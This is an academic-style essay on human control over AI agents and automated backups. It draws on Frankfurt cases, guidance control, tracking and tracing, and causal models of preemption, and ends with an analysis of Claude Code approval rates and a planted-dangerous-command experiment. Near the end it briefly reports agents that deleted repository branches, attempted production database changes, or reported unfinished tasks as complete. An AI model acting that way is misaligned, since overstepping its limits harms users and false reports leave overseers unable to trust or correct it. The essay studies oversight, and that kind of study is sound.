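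Some philosophers reply that Jones still has a small alternative. Black needs some earlier sign of what Jones is about to decide, such as a twitch of the face, and Jones might have shown a different sign. The lecture notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* call this the "flicker of freedom" response. A reviewer has a similar alternative if an AI agent will pay an invoice whatever she decides, because she can still log a refusal. That may help her avoid blame, but it does not stop the payment.

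Frankfurt's case is about responsibility, and we can't assume that its conclusion also holds for control. Frankfurt writes of Jones that "What action he performs is not up to him." The only thing up to Jones, in a way, is whether he acts on his own or because Black intervenes. Someone who thinks control means making a difference could accept all of this and say that Jones is responsible for an act he did not control. Defenders of the reasons view therefore need to identify a kind of control that Jones does have.

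### Guiding without alternatives

Fischer (1999), in *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, distinguishes two kinds of control. Regulative control requires alternatives the agent could really have taken. Guidance control does not, and Fischer says that people who have only this kind control their behaviour but do not have control over it. He thinks guidance control is the kind that moral responsibility requires.

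Fischer developed the idea with Mark Ravizza in a 1998 book, which *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes as its starting point. Guidance control has two conditions. First, the process that leads to the act must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a broad enough range of circumstances it would recognise strong reasons for or against the act and lead the agent to follow them. An agoraphobic who agrees that they ought to go outside to help someone, but cannot, fails this condition. Second, the process must be the agent's own, which excludes brainwashing and subliminal persuasion. Deciding an important matter by tossing a coin still meets this condition, because people who do that know they are relying on chance and cannot blame the coin.

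Responsiveness, like the but-for test, depends on what would have happened. The but-for test changes the choice and checks whether the outcome changes. Fischer and Ravizza keep the process that actually produced the choice, change the reasons that go into it, and ask whether the choice would change. Black is not part of that process, so Jones passes if a strong reason against the act would have led him to decide against it, even though Black would then have stepped in.

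Suppose that a reviewer examines a genuine invoice, decides to pay it and sends the money, but an AI agent would have sent it if she had refused. She has guidance control over what she did, although she was not pivotal for the payment. The reviewer with a real veto who signs everything is the opposite case. She is pivotal for every payment because each one depends on her signature, but she has no guidance control because she would sign even the crudest forgery.

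People can end up in that position without being careless. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses Herbert, a human resources executive with the final say over hiring. Herbert rejects an applicant, April, because a recommendation system advised it. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert cannot see its reasoning and justifiably trusts it because it is accredited. April's rejection depends on Herbert's decision, but he would have made the same decision however good her application was, as long as the system advised against her. Kozlovski reports an argument that Herbert is not accountable for the discrimination, because he was in no position to know that he was discriminating.

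### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend guidance control from a single mind to people and machines working together. They were writing about autonomous weapons. Many states and campaigners agreed that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over these weapons, but had no detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, since the person's whole task may be to press a button when a light comes on. A substantial causal contribution may not be enough either, if the person cannot appreciate what the system can do. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

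Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it if it had been false. Suppose you watch a tennis player win Wimbledon on television and conclude that he is this year's champion. He is, but rain had stopped play and the broadcaster was showing last year's final. You would have believed the same thing if he had lost, so on Nozick's theory you did not know it.

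A targeting system has to pass the same sort of test. If there are children at the target, it should detect them, and if there are none, it should not report any. It should also change its behaviour if the commanders' moral reasons change. A system can give good results and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. An invoice check could fail in the same way if it caught every forgery this year by detecting an odd typeface that one forger always used.

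Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and appreciates their own responsibility for it. The model is the drunk driver, who may be incapable at the moment of the crash but was capable when deciding to drink. Similarly, the reviewer who signs everything isn't guiding the payments when she signs, but responsibility for them traces back to her if she freely fell into the habit. If her managers set quotas that left no time to read invoices, responsibility traces back to them.

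Their example from aviation shows how far back responsibility can go. Pilots defer by default to collision-avoidance systems in emergencies, although they can override them. A pilot who could have checked the cockpit beforehand and did not may be responsible for a collision that he could no longer prevent. But pilots also rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, that person may be responsible instead.

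Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn the two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for:

- The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations within which it ought to operate, and the AI stays inside it.
- The humans and the AI have appropriate and mutually compatible representations.
- Each person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.
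- There are explicit links between what the AI does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

They call the domain in the first property a "moral operational design domain". Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated vehicle can operate, and the moral domain adds what the vehicle ought to do there. A hammer can injure a person, for example, but ought to be used only to drive nails. For an AI agent that pays invoices, the domain might include routine bills and exclude bills from any supplier under investigation.

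Under the property about proportion, a reviewer cannot be held responsible for payments if nobody reads her refusals. The property also restores the requirement that a person be able to change the outcome, which Frankfurt's case seemed to remove, because the ability and authority to control a system are powers to change what it does.

### Is the backup part of the process?

Fischer and Ravizza could leave Black out because he played no part in how Jones reached his decision. An AI agent that stands ready to pay whatever the reviewer refuses is harder to leave out, because tracking is a condition on whole systems and the agent is part of the company's payment system. If the reviewer had found that the invoice was forged and refused it, the agent would have paid it anyway. She has guidance control over her own act because her decision responds to reasons, but the payments do not respond to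 reasons, so they are not under meaningful human control.

The verdict is different for the driver with the emergency brake, although the driver seems to be in the same position. The system would have stopped the car if the driver had not braked, so the stop does not track the driver's reasons. But for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the reasons can also be those of designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers. The designers wanted cars not to hit people, so the emergency brake engages when somebody is in the way and otherwise lets the car drive on. The stop therefore answers to human reasons whether or not the driver acts.

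But-for dependence and the contribution and power scores treat these two cases alike, because in both, either the human or the backup alone was enough for the outcome, and the human acted while the backup was ready. The cases differ in whether the backup responds to anyone's reasons. The table also includes the three kinds of rubber stamp, and it assumes that each backup responds as it normally would.

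| Case | Is the human pivotal? | Does the human's decision respond to reasons? | Does the outcome respond to relevant human reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer pays a genuine invoice; AI agent would have paid it, forged or not | no | yes | no |
| Driver slows early; emergency brake stands ready | no | yes | yes, including the designers' |
| Unconditional approval, with no other check | yes | no | no |
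| Powerless approval by a careful reviewer; AI agent pays everything | no | yes | no |
| Redundant veto, when a payment stops | no | yes | yes |

The first and fourth rows have the same entries, but the reviewers play different roles. In the first, the reviewer's decision sends the money, as Jones's decision produced his act. In the fourth, the AI agent sends the money and the reviewer's approval has no effect, so she guides her signature but not the payment.

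### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues count an overseer as effective only if they have the causal power to change the relevant aspect of the situation. They derive this from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. People can reliably avert a harm only if they have causal power (some available action would avert it), self-control (they can carry that action out), epistemic access (they know that the harm is coming and what would help) and fitting intentions (they want to prevent it). The kind of power needed depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that rates university applicants it may be enough that staff can disregard a rating and report faults to the supplier.

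They argue that causal power, self-control and epistemic access are together sufficient for moral responsibility, and sum up effectiveness as "Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". They present the summary as an equivalence, which implies that a well-intentioned person without causal power is not morally responsible. That appears to contradict Frankfurt's example, in which Jones is responsible but had no power over which act he performed.

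How serious the contradiction is depends on what causal power means. Sterz and colleagues define it as the power to "establish a sufficient causal connection" to the relevant aspect of the world. Jones has this power because his decision was enough to produce the act, and the driver who brakes at the same instant as the emergency system has it too. But Sterz and colleagues also describe causal power as the ability to make a relevant change, and a backup that forces the same result removes that ability.

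Even on the stronger reading, both sides can be right about the cases that matter most to them, because Jones acts, whereas an overseer who lets a bad payment through fails to act. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, John sees a child in the water from a beach and decides not to try to save him. He doesn't know that the child will drown a second later, before anyone could reach him. John seems not to be responsible for failing to save the child, although he may well be responsible for deciding not to try.

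A reviewer who notices a forgery but does nothing about it, when her refusal would not have changed the outcome, is in John's position. We can criticise her for not trying, but it is much harder to hold her responsible for failing to stop the payment. An overseer's main job is to prevent bad outcomes, so Sterz and colleagues are right to require causal power for oversight. Frankfurt's case supports only the narrower conclusion that a person who approves something for her own reasons does not escape responsibility for that approval just because a backup was in place.

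Causal power also addresses a worry about tracking. Kozlovski describes tracking as a form of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values and goals. An AI system that followed human reasons perfectly but couldn't be stopped would therefore satisfy the tracking condition. Tracing would not rule it out if its designers understood it and accepted responsibility for it. Most people would hesitate to call this human control, because nobody could correct the system if it stopped following those reasons.

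### Deciding in advance

Two accounts from 2026 put more weight on setting goals beforehand than on approving acts. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to choose realistic goals and then reach them reliably, provided that success was not a "foregone conclusion". Reaching a goal by luck, such as by winning the lottery, does not count as reliable. A goal is a foregone conclusion if it would be reliably achieved even if nobody did anything, which is why humanity does not control the sunrise.

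They distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach it. Someone who wants an office kept at about 20°C needs heating and a thermostat, but does not have to adjust the temperature by hand. To have control, the entity must also be able to change its goals. They conclude that people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling an AI system, and can lose that control through AI disruption even if no AI gains control.

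In Frankfurt's case, this definition gives control to Black, who has set a goal, watches events and can secure the result, although he never needs to intervene. Jones cannot avoid performing the act. The definition suits automatic safeguards better than guidance control does, because it gives control to whoever installed the safeguard and can adjust it, even in a year when it is never triggered.

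Chin and colleagues also hold that control is relative to who has it and at what level. In their example, a delivery company sets the route and the driver decides how to drive it. Similarly, a finance director may control what a company spends its money on, even if the payment clerk has lost control of individual invoices.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) note that an AI agent may take dozens of small actions an hour. Reviewing each one would defeat the purpose of having the agent, while reviewing only the overall pattern may come too late. They propose that the person who delegates the work set a "normative agenda" in advance, stating the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back. The person then inspects what the agent did and revises the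 agenda.

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) applies the tracking condition to cars that can drive themselves some of the time, and distinguishes proximal from distal reasons. Proximal reasons are close to the action, such as the intention to brake now. Distal reasons are broader and further from it, such as the plan to get home safely. A car could respond perfectly to the driver's proximal reasons and still not follow that plan.

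In the main example, an AI agent handles correspondence for the head of a research group and declines some meetings on her behalf. There is a good reason for each refusal taken alone, but over a week most of them fall on students, who tend to ask at short notice, and she considers mentoring students an important part of her job. If the agent had asked her to approve each refusal, she might well have approved them all. She would then have been pivotal for every refusal, even though the overall pattern went against her reasons.

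Writing an agenda gives someone control only if changing it would change the agent's behaviour. Baum and colleagues require this, and say that setting an agenda and keeping logs as a formality does not count. Inspection can fail too, as in a live test they cite, where AI agents reported unfinished tasks as complete. A person who relied on those reports would have missed the failures. Baum and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent should not be deployed until it can meet the conditions for this kind of oversight.

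### Testing for reasons

The reasons view includes no numerical measure of control, but it does allow for degrees. Fischer and Ravizza require responsiveness across a broad enough range of circumstances, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept a reasonable threshold for reliability. An auditor could change one reason at a time and record how often the outcome changed as it should. But the score would depend on which reasons the auditor chose and how much weight each received. There is no fixed list of reasons to count, unlike the four possible combinations of choices by two agents with two options each.

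Checking the condition takes counterfactual tests even without a score. To test for but-for dependence, the auditor reverses the reviewer's choice and checks whether the payment changes. To test whether payments track reasons, the auditor has to change a reason and then let the reviewer, the AI agent and the automatic check all respond. The reason might be something the company cares about, or a fact about the invoice, such as whether it is genuine. Experiments that slip bad proposals into a reviewer's queue change a fact of this kind.

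The careful reviewer's veto is redundant because an automatic check refuses the same invoices. Suppose the company decides to stop paying suppliers that use forced labour, and nobody updates the check. The reviewer starts refusing those invoices, and the payments stop. If the company instead decides to allow emergency payments to new suppliers, which the check always blocks, her approval doesn't release them. The payments respond to her reasons for refusing but not to her reasons for paying. Coleman's two measures show the same asymmetry.

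Tracking a particular person's reasons depends on that person's power. The person's decision has to respond to the reasons, and the outcome has to respond to the decision. Reasons can also affect the outcome by another route, such as a rule written into an automatic check. Suppose a reviewer and an automatic check both refuse a forged invoice, and the payment is stopped. The payment system has tracked the reason to stop it, but an auditor cannot tell from this whether the reviewer was needed. To find out, the auditor would have to switch the check off, which is the kind of contingency that Chockler and Halpern use to assign responsibility.

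Sometimes the reasons do not settle a choice, and then no such test can assess it. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and argues that it is a problem for both tracking and tracing. Suppose a company has enough cash to pay only one of two suppliers this week, and the case for each is equally good. An AI agent that pays either of them acts in line with the company's reasons, but those reasons do not explain why it chose that supplier over the other. If the company wants a human to control that choice, a person has to make it.

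Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who disagree about which reasons are relevant may also disagree about whether a system tracks the relevant reasons. Two auditors could examine the same records from a payment system and reach different verdicts because one thinks the system should respond to late fees and the other thinks it should respond to the hardship of small suppliers.

### A share among humans

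On this view, the human and the AI system do not divide a fixed amount of control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the room's temperature. If an AI agent follows its owner's reasons more closely, the owner's control increases, even if the agent does all the work. On the difference-making view, by contrast, a more reliable AI system lowers the human's score whenever either one alone would be enough to produce the outcome.

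The influence of different people can still be divided. Payments may respond to the finance director's budget, a programmer's rules and the reviewer's refusals, while the legal duty to answer for them falls on somebody else. A company that reports a single percentage of human control leaves this out. A more informative report would list whose reasons the payments respond to, in which circumstances, and who understands the system well enough to answer for it. The careful reviewer's entry would record that her refusals stop payments but her approvals cannot release a payment that the check has blocked.

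## Whether it matters who acts first

Preemption is the first point on which the views disagree. Suppose a driver and an emergency brake would each have stopped the car, and the driver acted first. Most people would credit the driver, which fits the contribution view. The order doesn't matter on the difference-making view, because the car would have stopped anyway, or on the standing-power view, because the driver had the same options either way.

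### Suzy's rock and Billy's

In the rock-throwing example, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle, and Billy's, thrown just as accurately, would have shattered it a moment later.

The simplest model has three variables, each with the value 1 or 0: whether Suzy throws (ST), whether Billy throws (BT) and whether the bottle shatters (BS). The bottle shatters if either of them throws, so BS = ST ∨ BT, which is the either-suffices arrangement. Suzy and Billy have identical positions in this model, and each gets a degree of responsibility of 1/2. That fits a case where both rocks land together, but here Billy's rock never touched the intact bottle.

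Halpern and Pearl's remedy is to add two variables, "Suzy's rock hits" (SH) and "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle" (BH):

- SH = ST, so Suzy's rock hits if she throws.
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH, so Billy's rock hits if he throws and hers has not hit.
- BS = SH ∨ BH, so the bottle shatters if either rock hits.

Both children throw, and Suzy's rock hits the bottle (SH = 1) while Billy's does not (BH = 0). Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, tests Suzy's throw by holding BH at its actual value, 0. If Suzy then does not throw, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw fails the same test because Suzy's rock hits whether or not he throws, and the bottle shatters either way, no matter which variables are held at their actual values. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out that the analyst may not set SH to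 0 to make Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock did hit. Billy's throw is therefore not a cause, and his degree of responsibility is 0.

Suzy's score is less settled. In the richer model, Chockler and Halpern give her 1, or 1/2 if the analyst rules out a contingency in which Billy's accurate throw misses. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) also gives her 1/2, but because it counts Billy's miss, which is held fixed, as well as her throw. She would also score 1 if she had thrown alone, so only the score of 1/2 reflects Billy's presence as a backup.

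According to *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), an analyst who wants to call Suzy's throw the cause and not Billy's needs a variable whose value depends on whose rock shattered the bottle. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) suggests a single variable with three values: unbroken, shattered by Suzy's rock, or shattered by Billy's. With that variable, even the ordinary but-for test identifies Suzy's throw as the cause, because without it the value would have been "shattered by Billy's."

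### Three stops

Backup automation produces three versions of the story. In each of them the car stops.

- The driver brakes for a pedestrian. The emergency brake would have stopped the car if the driver had not.
- The emergency brake stops the car while the driver's foot is on its way to the pedal. The driver would have braked in time.
- The emergency brake engages for a plastic bag. Pressing the accelerator would cancel its braking, but the driver presses it only after the car has stopped.

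The table gives each view's verdict on the driver, assuming that the emergency brake never fails.

| What happened | Difference-making | Contribution | Standing power | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes; system would have | none | driver is a cause, system is not | driver can always stop the car but cannot keep it moving | the stop answers to the driver's and the designers' reasons |
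| System brakes; driver would have | none | system is a cause, driver is not | the same | the stop answers to the designers' reasons, which the driver shares |
| Driver's override comes too late | none from the override | none from the override | some, if a timely override would have worked | nobody had a reason to want this stop |

When the system brakes before the driver does, the credit on the contribution view goes to the system instead of the driver, although the driver's power and the difference the driver made are unchanged. It is also easier to check whether the system would have braked than whether the driver would have. An engineer can replay the sensor data to find out what the system would have done, but there is no equivalent test for the driver, and a foot moving toward the pedal is only evidence that the driver would have braked.

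In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) model a car that a driver and a driving assistant control together. If there is an obstacle, the car hits it only if neither brakes. When the driver is distracted, the assistant brakes, and its braking is a but-for cause of the car avoiding a collision. If one puts an attentive driver into the same equations, both brake and neither is a but-for cause, even though the assistant does the same thing as before.

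They also prove a result that helps explain what credit for being first means. Suppose that an agent's action is a cause on Halpern's 2015 definition, and that the facts held fixed to show this are all choices by other agents. Then the agent and those others together had a strategy that would have avoided the outcome, provided that everyone else behaved as the model prescribes. For example, suppose a driver slows early, so the emergency brake never engages. The fact held fixed is that the system did not brake, so the driver and the system together could have let the car run on, though the driver alone could not. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a case with the same structure, in which Billy throws only if Suzy does not.

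If the driver brakes a moment before the system does, the fact held fixed is that the system's command had no effect. Nobody chose that, so the result about joint strategies no longer applies. The contribution view still credits the driver, but the credit doesn't correspond to anything the driver could have decided, alone or with the system.

### Overriding too late

An override that comes too late does not affect the outcome, but the delay before it may. Suppose an AI agent announces each payment and sends it an hour later unless the reviewer vetoes it. The reviewer vetoes one payment after 61 minutes, when the agent has already sent it. A veto within the hour would have stopped it, so the reviewer's silence during that hour is a but-for cause of the payment.

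Baum and Laux, too, distinguish cases by whether a person can intervene before an output takes effect, not by how much time passes. Someone who checks a day's payments in one batch before their release can still stop any of them, but a check the next morning, after they have gone out, can only influence later payments.

The standing-power verdict depends on the same deadline. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* treats people as able to have done otherwise if, at some point in the decision process, they had a strategy to prevent the outcome. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) requires that they had an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. In its example, a car and a lorry collide at a traffic light that had turned yellow. The car's driver is responsible because driving on would certainly have avoided the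 collision. No action open to the lorry driver would have guaranteed that.

By these standards, the driver whose car stopped for a plastic bag could have prevented the stop only if there was an earlier moment when pressing the accelerator would have worked. Emergency braking may happen too fast for there to be such a moment.

### What a better backup takes away

Suppose the emergency brake works with probability q when the driver does nothing, and the driver's own braking always works. Then:

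P(stop if the driver brakes) = 1

P(stop if the driver does not brake) = q

difference made by the driver = 1 − q

With no backup, q is 0 and the driver scores 1. At q = 0.9 the score is 0.1, and at q = 0.99 it is 0.01, although the driver saw the same pedestrian and pressed the same pedal each time. If the driver's braking works only with probability h, and the driver and backup fail independently, the score is h(1 − q).

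q should reflect the conditions in which the driver braked. Suppose the system works 98 per cent of the time on dry days and 18 per cent of the time in heavy rain, and it rains heavily one day in ten. The system works 90 per cent of the time on average, but a driver who brakes makes a difference of 0.82 in heavy rain and only 0.02 on a dry day.

The backup brake reduces the driver's control only by making it harder to keep the car moving. The driver can still stop the car every time, but if the driver doesn't brake, the car now runs on with probability 1 − q instead of with certainty. This loss shouldn't matter when there is a pedestrian in the road, but it might matter to the driver when the system brakes for a plastic bag on a motorway.

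A single score hides this distinction. A regulator who used 1 − q to measure human control would record a steep fall as brakes improved, and a manufacturer could raise the score by fitting a worse brake. The degree of responsibility has the same drawback, since it also falls as backups are added. (Whether people also assign less responsibility to a driver whom a machine could have replaced is a question for experiments.)

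The usual reply is that someone also decided to have the backup, and that this decision needs its own score. If the driver fails to brake, switching the system on raises the probability of a stop from 0 to q, which is 0.9 in the example. For a driver who brakes 95 per cent of the time, the average difference is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. Switching the system on and braking therefore each matter more when the other is less likely to stop the car.

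The two scores should stay separate because different people may make the two choices. The manufacturer may fix the trigger distance, the law may limit the range of settings, and the owner may or may not be able to switch the system off. If the driver can neither set the distance nor switch the system off, some of the control the driver lost has gone to the manufacturer or the legislator.

Baum and Laux count a setting made in advance as human involvement in a running system only if people can revise it while the system is in service, in response to how it behaves. They treat a choice nobody can revisit as part of the design. They also hold that such settings influence the decision process but cannot make a person causally necessary for a single decision. That seems too strict if "necessary" is meant in the but-for sense. If a pedestrian steps out at a distance where the car stops in time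 under the longer trigger setting but would not under the shorter one, the owner who chose the longer setting made the difference to that stop.

A backup can also change how the driver behaves. Suppose a driver looks at a phone only because the car has an emergency brake, and the brake then saves a pedestrian whom the driver would otherwise have seen. Halpern discusses a similar case, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. All three versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition make the antidote a cause of the survival, because with the poison held fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote. Halpern accepts that this seems unreasonable.

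If we replace Billy's throw with "no poison", the equations are the same as when Billy waits as a backup, where most people would call Suzy a cause. The definition therefore can't distinguish the two cases. Halpern's solution is to ask which circumstances are normal. In the car example, the brake's credit then depends on whether we treat an attentive driver as the normal case, which the order of events does not determine.

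### Six kinds of overdetermination

Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025) provide a more exact vocabulary for these cases in *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*. A labelled transition system maps the states a situation can be in and the events that lead from one state to the next. The paper uses "overdetermination" broadly, to include preemption. Its running example is an electric chair with two switches, either of which completes the circuit.

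Their test compares four runs of the same situation: the actual one, one without the first agent's act, one without the second agent's act, and one without either. The outcome is overdetermined if it occurs in the first three runs but not in the fourth. They then sort the cases by what happened to the second of the two causal routes to the outcome. The car examples below apply these types to the driver and the emergency brake.

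| Type | What happens to the second route | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Early preemption | something on the first route cuts it off | the driver slows early, and the gap never shrinks to the trigger distance |
| Late preemption | the outcome itself cuts it off | the system is about to brake when the car comes to rest |
| Symmetric | it finishes at the same time and brings about the same condition | both commands put the brakes fully on at the same instant |
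| Trumping | it finishes later and brings about a condition that already holds | the driver has put the brakes fully on, and the system then orders full braking |
| Synchronous duplicative | it finishes at the same time by a different condition | the driver presses the pedal as the system applies a separate parking brake |
| Asynchronous duplicative | it finishes later by a different condition | the system applies the parking brake a moment after the driver presses the pedal |

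Trumping is the most useful addition for questions of control. When the driver brakes first and the system's command reaches the brakes while the car is still slowing, the command arrives before the outcome occurs. This distinguishes the case from late preemption, though many people would call it that. Sarmiento and colleagues place such cases closer to symmetric overdetermination, while other philosophers regard trumping as an instance of one of the existing types. In a formal language that does not let an event bring about a condition that already holds, the same case counts as early preemption.

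The typology also lets researchers test theories of causation on whole classes of cases. Sarmiento and colleagues call a theory sensitive to preemption if it counts only the first agent's act as a cause in preemption cases, and sensitive to duplication if it counts both acts as causes in duplicative and symmetric cases. They prove that an earlier definition of their own, based on the NESS test, is sensitive to both, which is better evidence for it than correct results in a few examples.

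Their test also takes little compute. The time needed to check two events grows linearly with the number of time steps, whereas computing the degree of responsibility is intractable in general. An auditor with a good simulator of the car could remove the driver's braking, then the system's, then both.

The test removes events that happened, but an emergency brake that never engaged leaves no braking event to remove. The auditor would have to remove something earlier, such as the act of switching the system on. The definition also requires the outcome to occur at the same time step in the first three runs. Taken literally, this excludes a backup that would have stopped the car one step later, even though Sarmiento and colleagues present late preemption as a special case of their definition. Longer time steps would include this case, so the verdict depends on how finely the auditor divides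 time.

Sarmiento and colleagues acknowledge that whether a case counts as early or late preemption can depend on how much detail the description includes. In one of their examples, a victim has drunk poison, but a gunman kills the victim before it works. In a coarse description, the death itself stops the poison, so this is late preemption. In a more detailed one, the bullet causes bleeding that keeps the poison from spreading, so it is early preemption. They note that adding "hits" variables to the rock-throwing story also changes it from late to early preemption.

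### When the order is real

The order of two actions matters to control if reversing it would change what someone could still do or what the outcome was like. A veto can stop a payment before the money leaves but not afterwards. A driver who slows early stops gently and keeps the emergency brake from taking over, while a driver who leaves it to the system stops hard. On the reasons view, the early driver's judgement has also guided how the car stopped, even though Frankfurt's argument about backups suggests that the driver's responsibility does not depend on having been able to prevent the stop.

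The length of the interval between two actions does not decide whether their order matters. Suppose a company sets its AI agent to release payments a few milliseconds after asking for approval. No reviewer can refuse in time, so the reviewer loses control over every payment. But suppose a driver's brake command and an automated system's arrive three milliseconds apart, in varying order, and the car always stops at the same spot. Whichever command arrives first on a given day may count as the cause, but it would be odd to say that control over the car changes from day to day.

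The order can also come entirely from the causal model. In Halpern's example, lightning and an arsonist's match together start a forest fire, and either would have been enough. In the simplest model, his 2015 definition makes each of them part of a cause. If the analyst adds a variable for "the match alone started the fire", and lets the forest burn if there is lightning or if that variable is 1, the lightning becomes the only cause and the match is no longer part of one, although the fire is the same. Halpern considers this a feature, because adding the variable shows that the analyst cares whether the fire was due to the lightning.

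That defence is less convincing when the analyst works for one of the parties. Suppose the driver and the emergency brake act at the same instant. A manufacturer that adds only the variable "the driver stopped the car without the system" can report that its brake alone caused the stop. The driver's lawyer can add only "the system stopped the car without the driver" and report that the driver alone caused it. If the analyst adds both variables and a third for "both together", the driver and the brake each count as a cause. An auditor checking a claim about who acted first should therefore ask for the timed record of both commands and the variables the claim depends on.

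## Whether an approval or a duplicated veto shows human control

Even when the order of events is undisputed, the views differ on what an approval proves. If an action needed the reviewer's signature, the reviewer gets full credit on the difference-making and contribution views, but signing adds nothing to their standing power. On the reasons view, the signature counts only if the reviewer would have refused a bad proposal, and a list of approvals can't show whether they would have.

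Some of the most detailed figures on approvals concern Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. It edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, and in its manual mode it asks for permission first.

### What an approval rate can mean

Users accept 93 per cent of these permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

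Anthropic takes the 97 per cent as a sign that many people click through by reflex, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The rate alone can't show which explanation is right. Let b be the share of proposals that are bad, c the share of bad proposals that the reviewer refuses, and f the share of good ones that the reviewer refuses. Then:

refusal rate = b × c + (1 − b) × f

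The log supplies only the left-hand side. These invented reviewers each refuse 30 of 1,000 proposals, and so approve 97 per cent:

| Reviewer | Bad proposals received | Bad proposals refused | Good proposals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every bad proposal | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Refuses 3 in 100 at random | 30 | about 1 | about 29 |
| Misses most bad proposals | 200 | 30 | 0 |
| Never receives a bad proposal | 0 | 0 | 30 |

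The last reviewer may be the most powerful of the four. In 1937 the political scientist Carl Friedrich described the rule of anticipated reactions, under which people with power often don't need to use it because others anticipate what they would do and adjust. A parliament may never vote down a budget because the finance minister drops everything it would reject, so a count of the votes would show no sign of parliament's influence. An AI agent can adjust in the same way if it learns from its instructions or earlier refusals what the reviewer won't accept. A reviewer who signs everything would therefore have an approval rate of 100 per cent, but so would one whose veto is so well anticipated that the agent never proposes anything bad.

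An anticipated veto keeps bad invoices out of the queue through the reviewer's known standard, so crediting it requires a comparison that varies that standard. Changing today's approval to a refusal shows only that the reviewer could have stopped a good invoice. If the agent would have proposed the same invoices to a reviewer with a quite different standard, its restraint comes from somewhere else, perhaps from the developer who trained it, and the credit belongs there.

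Anticipation can't be the whole explanation for Claude Code. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that attempted changes to a live production database. In August Anthropic also reported on sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those where an automatic check had replaced the approval prompts. Flagged sessions are not typical, and users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the users of each mode. But the 6.3 per cent shows that people with a veto received harmful proposals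 and did not stop them.

The rejected plans are harder to interpret. They suggest that users will refuse when they have a view, and users can more easily compare a plan with what they wanted than judge a line of shell code. Plans also invite revision, so many rejections may be requests for changes. The contrast between plans and commands supports the fatigue explanation only if both deserve refusal about equally often, which nobody has shown.

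Approval rates also exclude actions that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5 per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had rules that Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. Approval rates therefore at least partly exclude people who tire of prompts.

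Some people exercise control in ways that approvals don't record. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes how they set constraints in advance, follow the agent's work as it runs and review the result afterwards. Someone who has already ruled out the dangerous options can reasonably approve what remains without much thought. The same study warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell such agents, called approval fatigue a core vulnerability when responding to a consultation.

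### One dangerous command per session

One can get past the equation with three unknowns by planting a proposal known to be bad and seeing whether the reviewer refuses it. Anthropic did this in the experiment it published in August 2026.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run it, since only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic also had its automatic check, an AI model that judges each action before it runs, assess the same commands.

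The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while the check blocked 937 (89 per cent). The check blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers refused only 6 that the check had allowed. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

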